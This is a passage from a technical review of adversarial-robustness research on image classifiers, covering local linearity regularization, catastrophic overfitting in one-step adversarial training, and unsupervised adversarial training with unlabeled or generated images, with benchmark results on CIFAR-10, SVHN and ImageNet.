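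At the larger radius of 16/255, LLR did not improve robustness. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training and 7.5% for the denoising network. Its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, compared with 64.1% and 66.8%. Qin and colleagues suggested that this radius is too large to be a meaningful test. In a photograph of a bobsled, for example, the attack erased the curb beside the track and drew faint shapes on the white background, changes that a person can easily see.

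### AutoAttack and the 2020 recipe

The CIFAR-10 figure is the only published one that AutoAttack did not lower; AutoAttack's result was 52.84%. Croce and Hein pointed out that the original test used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which took far more computation than AutoAttack.

In the same retest, LLR scored slightly lower than two simpler methods that also used no extra data. The published TRADES model had 53.08% robust accuracy, at a radius just under 8/255. A network with ordinary adversarial training had 53.42%, after its designers stopped training before its robustness on new images began to decline.

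DeepMind's next record came from a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, with Qin as second author, which used TRADES rather than LLR. With larger networks and averaged parameters, it reached 57.20% on CIFAR-10 without extra data. The study mentions LLR among the defenses outside its scope, so it did not compare the two methods directly. By 2024 the best figure had risen to 73.71% under AutoAttack, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* for a network trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic.

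### Why one-step training collapses

LLR had more influence on research into one-step training. If the loss is linear within the radius, FGSM's single step is the best possible attack. In practice, one-step training often works for a while and then fails suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked such a failure in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the loss stopped being linear. They measured linearity by the cosine of the angle between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby, which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. This cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

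The same collapse occurred in a small network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, the cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to one-step adversarial training:

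$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla \ell(x),\, \nabla \ell(x+\eta)\big)$$

GradAlign chooses the point x + η at random, so it avoids LLR's search for the worst perturbation. At 8/255, it reached 47.58% accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts, compared with 50.04% for ten-step adversarial training. At 16/255, one-step training from a random start fell to 0%, while GradAlign reached 28.88% and ten-step training 33.24%.

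The same experiments show that two-step adversarial training can be enough at this radius with the right settings, which weakens the observation Qin and colleagues started from. Two-step training had given them 0%, but here it reached 48.43%, more than two-step LLR had. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used sign steps of half the radius and no random start. They suspected that the earlier failure came from the learning-rate schedule and from using Adam for the attack. They evaluated with a weaker attack than MultiTargeted, but they judged the gap too large for that to explain, and their network was smaller.

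Later methods reduced the computation needed for the linearity penalty. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, used one-step adversarial training and penalized the same prediction error as LLR. Their best version kept 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.4% for ten-step TRADES, and took about 3% as long to train. Part of the gain came from a separate technique that stops the training loss from falling too low; without it, accuracy was 44.3%.

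Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed double backpropagation with a penalty called ELLE, which needs only loss values. ELLE takes two random points near an image and a third point on the line between them. If the loss is linear, its value at the third point equals the weighted average of its values at the other two, so ELLE penalizes the squared difference between that value and the average. In the earlier one-number example, the losses at δ = −0.1 and δ = 0.1 are 0.15 and 0.55, which average 0.35. The loss at the midpoint is 0.2, so the difference is 0.15. Training took 6.3 minutes, compared with 5.1 for plain FGSM training and 15.9 for GradAlign. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when the loss shows signs of becoming nonlinear.

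| Training method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR variant | 42.18% | 16.92% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 46.95% | 24.77% |

The LLR variant in this comparison uses a random perturbation instead of the worst one, so its low score does not measure how well the original method works. None of the linearity penalties matched ten-step training, and the gap was much wider at the larger radius.

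Training can make the loss more linear without explicitly aiming to. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prevented the collapse at 16/255 just by adding random noise to each image before the one-step attack. This gave 29.40% accuracy under the 50-step attack, about the same as GradAlign, with almost no extra computation. Three other ways of altering the training images ended at 0%. Niu and colleagues found that the noise made the loss more linear, and attributed the improvement to this.

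Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, questioned whether robustness requires linearity. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. When they kept the loss linear with GradAlign, robustness never collapsed. Without GradAlign, robustness kept rising after linearity had fallen, then declined, and later recovered although linearity was close to zero. They concluded that linearity is probably sufficient to prevent the collapse but not necessary. The evidence that it isn't necessary is thin, because it comes from one small network and a ten-step PGD attack. That attack is least reliable when the loss is far from linear, so some of the recovered robustness may be gradient masking.

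### ImageNet since 2019

LLR's 47.0% was the ImageNet record at 4/255 until *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), which reports 58.6% robust and 82.2% clean accuracy with a larger and more modern network. The method keeps ordinary adversarial training but replaces ReLU with a smooth activation function, as Qin and colleagues had done for their penalty. On a standard ResNet-50, this change raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% without extra computation. On CIFAR-10, however, Gowal and colleagues found in 2020 that one smooth function, Swish, worked best and that others did not necessarily help. In Qin and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments with the larger network, softplus raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 46.89% to 49.79% under MultiTargeted but did not improve TRADES.

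*VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at this radius is now about 64% under AutoAttack. It covers 30 robust models with clean accuracies from 50% to 84%, all but one trained without additional data. Short attacks have also become normal in ordinary adversarial training at this scale. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four robust ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255 with three PGD steps, one more than LLR needed.

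## Unsupervised adversarial training: replacing labels with unlabeled images

Local linearization reduces the computation needed for robust training, but robust classifiers also seem to need extra training images. In 2019, Uesato and colleagues asked whether those images need labels, since a program can easily collect unlabeled ones from the web. In their method, unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), a network learns the classes from a small labeled set and learns to resist attacks largely from a bigger unlabeled one.

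### Separating classification from smoothness

If a network misclassifies an image under attack, either it already misclassified the clean image or the attack changed its prediction. The adversarial risk is therefore at most the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the predicted class, y is the correct one, and ℓ is 1 if its two arguments differ and 0 if they agree. The first term, the classification loss, is the error rate on clean images. The second, the smoothness loss, is the share of images whose prediction an attacker can change, and it does not involve the label y. The smoothness loss is usually larger. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, it is at least 41%, while the classification loss is about 13%.

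TRADES relies on nearly the same split but computes both terms on labeled images. Uesato and colleagues computed the smoothness term on unlabeled images, in three ways:

- **Online targets (UAT-OT).** The network's current prediction on the clean image serves as the target. Training penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between that prediction and the one on the perturbed image.
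- **Fixed targets (UAT-FT).** An ordinary, non-robust classifier, trained on the labeled images alone, assigns a pseudo-label to each unlabeled image. Adversarial training then treats the pseudo-labels as if they were correct.
- **Both (UAT++).** The loss is that of UAT-FT plus five times the UAT-OT penalty, with the same perturbed image used for both.

Online targets allow a trivial solution in which the network gives every class the same probability on every unlabeled image. Such a network is perfectly stable but useless, and the first attempts produced networks like this. To prevent this, Uesato and colleagues treated the prediction on the clean image as a constant when updating the parameters, so that training could change only the prediction on the perturbed image. UAT++ gave the best results, and they used it for most of their experiments.

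### Why one label can be enough

The theoretical argument uses a simple model from Schmidt and colleagues. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + z$$

The vector θ* is fixed but unknown and has length √d, and z is random noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one labeled example is enough for high clean accuracy, but that every algorithm needs at least on the order of ε²√d / log d examples for robust accuracy.

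Uesato and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that only one of these examples needs a label. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, one labeled example and on the order of ε²√d unlabeled ones give, with high probability, a robust error of at most 1%. The procedure is a version of UAT-FT. It builds a first classifier with weights y₀x₀ from the labeled example (x₀, y₀), uses it to assign a pseudo-label ŷ to every unlabeled example x, and averages ŷx over the unlabeled examples to get the final weights.

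The first classifier labels a new example correctly if the following product is positive, where z₀ and z are the noise in the two examples after multiplication by their labels:

$$(\theta^* + z_0)\cdot(\theta^* + z) = d + \theta^*\cdot(z_0 + z) + z_0\cdot z$$

The signal is d, the squared length of θ*. The middle term grows only as d^(3/4), so it is negligible compared with the signal when d is large. The last term, noise times noise, has a standard deviation of σ²√d, which is at most d/1024. This term would have to be about a thousand times its typical size to produce a wrong label.

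The same classifier is not robust, because an attacker can shift every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction. The noise in the weights is about σ per coordinate, so these shifts lower the score by roughly εσd, which exceeds the signal once σ is larger than 1/ε. Averaging m examples divides the noise in the weights by √m, so the attack fails if m is larger than about ε²σ². Since σ² can grow as √d, this gives the ε²√d in the theorem. Averaging requires correct labels, which the first classifier can supply.

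The theorem describes how the requirement grows with d, but offers little guidance on how many photographs a real network needs. For inputs of 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, the limit on σ is about 0.23, and one labeled example would be enough for a robust classifier when ε is small.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) independently proved almost the same result in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They also showed that when only a fraction α of the unlabeled data is relevant and the rest is pure noise, the total amount needed grows as 1/α². If half the data is irrelevant, the procedure therefore needs about four times as much. Their training method, robust self-training, is UAT-FT with the TRADES loss. Zhai and colleagues and Najafi and colleagues also proposed using unlabeled data for robustness at about the same time, but neither group added new images to CIFAR-10.

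### Training with a few thousand labels

To test the idea on real images, Uesato and colleagues removed most of the labels from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. On CIFAR-10, they kept 4,000 labels and added 32,000 unlabeled images, using a radius of 8/255. On SVHN, they kept 1,000 labels and added 60,000 unlabeled images, using a radius of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows robust accuracy under FGSM-20.

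| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels, no other images | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| Few labels plus unlabeled images (UAT++) | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| The same images, all with labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

According to the abstract, UAT captures over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labeled images would bring. But in the table, UAT++ gained 21.6 of a possible 23.0 points (94%) on CIFAR-10 and 18.4 of 20.2 points (91%) on SVHN. Elsewhere the paper gives 97.6% and 97.9%. These appear to be ratios of the final accuracies, since 54.1 is about 97.5% of 55.5 and 84.4 is 97.9% of 86.2. Such a ratio would be high even for a method that gained little, because the network trained on few SVHN labels already reaches 77% of the fully labeled accuracy.

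The corrected figures are still large, but two details of the setup favor UAT. Uesato and colleagues tested these networks only with FGSM-20, and their later results show that UAT loses more accuracy than other methods under stronger attacks. They also used 10,000 labeled validation images from each dataset to tune the learning-rate schedule, so the CIFAR-10 experiment drew on 14,000 labels. Accuracy fell to 51.9% with 2,000 training labels and 47.7% with 1,000.

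Carmon and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SVHN with many more labels. At a radius of 4/255, a network trained on 73,000 labeled images had 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding 531,000 unlabeled images raised this to 86.0%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%. Here the unlabeled images did bring over 95% of the improvement that the labeled ones brought. But this was an easy case, because the first classifier mislabeled only 1.6% of the added images.

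### How much wrong labels matter

Pseudo-labels contain errors, and Uesato and colleagues measured how much these errors harm adversarial training. They used one part of the CIFAR-10 training set to train the classifier that assigns pseudo-labels, and another 20,000 images, of which 4,000 kept their true labels, to train the robust network. They varied the classifier's error rate from 48% to 7% by increasing the number of images it was trained on from 500 to 20,000.

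Robust accuracy hardly changed until about 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. With 48% wrong, it was still 6.3 points higher than that of the best network trained without unlabeled images. When the wrong labels were assigned at random, even a 50% error rate lowered robust accuracy by less than ten points. Ordinary training was much more sensitive to errors in the pseudo-labels. Its clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for every additional percentage point of error.

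Their explanation follows from the split of the risk. The network learns nothing useful about cats from a cat image labeled "dog", but it still learns to keep its prediction constant around that image. The result for online targets fits this explanation, since UAT-OT uses no pseudo-labels and still beat the purely supervised methods by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10.

### The CIFAR-10 record

Uesato and colleagues next kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and looked for additional images in 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators had built this collection automatically from web searches for 75,062 words, and CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of it. Most of the collection has nothing to do with the ten classes, so the team filtered it in three steps:

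1. Keep images whose search word names a CIFAR-10 class or a kind of it. This left about 2 million images, half of them found with words for dogs.
2. Remove near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images.
3. Rank the rest by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and take the same number from the top of each class.

Nobody labeled these images by hand, but the classifier that selected them had learned from the full labeled dataset.

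| Method | Added images | Layers | Clean | FGSM-20 | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++ | 100,000 | 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++ | 500,000 | 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 70 | 86.75% | 62.89% | 55.04% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

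The paper's claim of a new record compares the last row with the first, a gain of 3.72 points under the MultiTargeted attack. At the same depth, 200,000 extra images gained only 0.77 points over TRADES, little more than the sampling error. The other 2.95 points came with a network three times as deep. Uesato and colleagues used deeper networks because the smaller ones could no longer fit the enlarged training set, so the added depth may have made the extra images useful. But they did not train a 106-layer TRADES network without the extra images, so the two effects cannot be separated. Their own standard adversarial training, with 34 layers, reached 47.10%. UAT++ beat that by 6.25 points, but it also includes a penalty much like that of TRADES.

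The first version of the paper reported higher scores. Its added data excluded only exact copies of test images, so near-duplicates remained and the networks had in effect trained on some of the test set. According to the revised paper, this raised robust accuracy by about 0.5 to 2 points in all experiments. The figures in the table come from the revised version.

Adding 500,000 images lowered both clean and robust accuracy, which Uesato and colleagues attributed to images that do not belong to any of the ten classes. *C-Score*, a 2026 paper on learning with few labels, points out that a classifier's confidence can become an unreliable guide to label quality when the unlabeled images differ from the labeled ones. This is one reason why ranking by confidence does not remove images from outside the ten classes.

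Carmon and colleagues also added 500,000 images from the same collection and gained about seven points over TRADES, so the number of images was probably not the problem in itself. They ignored the search words and trained a classifier to tell CIFAR-10 images from the rest of the collection. Uesato and colleagues, who used the search words, had only about 50,000 candidates for classes such as deer and frog, and had to duplicate images to fill some classes. When Carmon and colleagues mixed in random images, a set with about 80% relevant images worked nearly as well as their full selection, and one with 50% still gave a clear gain.

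### Stronger attacks and the margin loss

AutoAttack largely confirmed the record figure. Croce and Hein measured 56.03%, against the published 56.30%. They measured 59.53% for Carmon and colleagues' network, which had only 28 layers. That was 3.5 points above UAT but three points below the network's published 62.5%, which came from a weaker attack.

The choice of attack had hidden this difference. Under FGSM-20, the two best networks were about one point apart, with UAT ahead, and Carmon and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which training loss was better. In Croce and Hein's retest, UAT also led under an untargeted attack, 62.03% to 60.64%. When they targeted each wrong class separately, UAT's accuracy fell by 5.76 points and the other network's by 1.10.

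A likely cause is the loss that Uesato and colleagues used to generate adversarial examples during training. They chose the margin loss, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes, because it made the attack converge faster. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy by training a 28-layer network with each loss, using 500,000 extra images. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the two networks looked about equally robust, with 61.53% accuracy for the margin loss and 61.46% for cross-entropy. Under a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, accuracy fell to 55.18% for the margin loss and 58.41% for cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues concluded that training with the margin loss causes noticeable gradient masking.

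The best UAT network shows the same pattern. Its robust accuracy was 63.65% under FGSM-20, 61.10% under untargeted PGD with 20 restarts, and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. We can only infer that the margin loss caused this fall, because Gowal and colleagues did not retrain the UAT++ network. Uesato and colleagues had checked for gradient masking and found little. SPSA, which needs no gradients, left accuracy at 64.9%, so it was a weaker attack than PGD. But on some of the images that only MultiTargeted could break, PGD ended at different losses from different starting points, which they noted as a sign of masking.

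The 2020 study also provided the controlled comparison that the 2019 record lacked. With the network and training method unchanged, adding pseudo-labeled images from the Carmon selection raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. With TRADES, it rose from 51.91% to 59.45%. A much wider network with 70 layers reached 65.88% with the extra images and 57.20% without them. The unlabeled images therefore added 7.5 to 8.7 points, far more than the 0.77 points in the 2019 comparison at equal depth.

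The selection of unlabeled images mattered here too. Gowal and colleagues repeated the Carmon procedure with a different classifier and obtained 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. Raising the share of unlabeled images in each batch to 70% added almost another percentage point.

Carmon and colleagues found that the extra images also improved robustness when it was measured without relying on any attack. They used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, this proves, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation within a certain radius can change the result. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the extra images raised the accuracy guaranteed in this way from 58.6% to 63.8%.

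### From web images to generated images

In the summer of 2020, researchers at MIT and New York University took down 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection they had created and the source of these images. Research by Abeba Birhane, then a PhD candidate in Ireland, had found racist and misogynistic labels in it, as Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) reports. The collection also contained photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set*. Its creators apologized and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said the labels came automatically from a dictionary database. They considered the collection too large, and its images too small, to check reliably by hand.

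Automatic collection had made the images easy to gather, but it was also the reason they were withdrawn. Researchers have since turned to images from diffusion models, which learn to convert random noise into pictures resembling their training data. A classifier can label these images, as in UAT, or the diffusion model can generate images of a requested class. Diffusion models can produce an almost unlimited number of images that stay close to CIFAR-10, which addresses the problem that had limited UAT to 200,000 images.

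The 2024 record of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, from a 94-layer network trained with 300 million generated images, is still the highest reliable figure on RobustBench. A modified version of this network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66%, achieved with 50 million generated images. Gowal and colleagues reached 36.88% on CIFAR-100 in 2020 with images from the web.

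Further gains from data alone seem to require far more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, still gives about 74% as the record and puts the computation used for training at more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted to these experiments levels off at about 90%, and reaching that would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the generator's internal representations of images as a training signal, which improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

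These records used all the CIFAR-10 labels, so they show that extra images help, but not whether a few thousand labels are enough. A smaller line of research continues to study that question. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) also uses pseudo-labels followed by adversarial training, but tries to reduce the number of unlabeled images needed. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) combines partly labeled data with contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent related images similarly and unrelated ones differently.

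UAT still needs labels for testing, because robust accuracy is based on the number of correct answers. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) tested robustness without labels in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*. They measured, for example, how often an attack moves the network's representation of an image closer to a different image's representation than to the original one. Their framework for label-free attacks includes the online-target version of UAT as a special case. Adversarial training with label-free attacks tripled the certified accuracy of MOCOv2, a network that learns image representations without labels.
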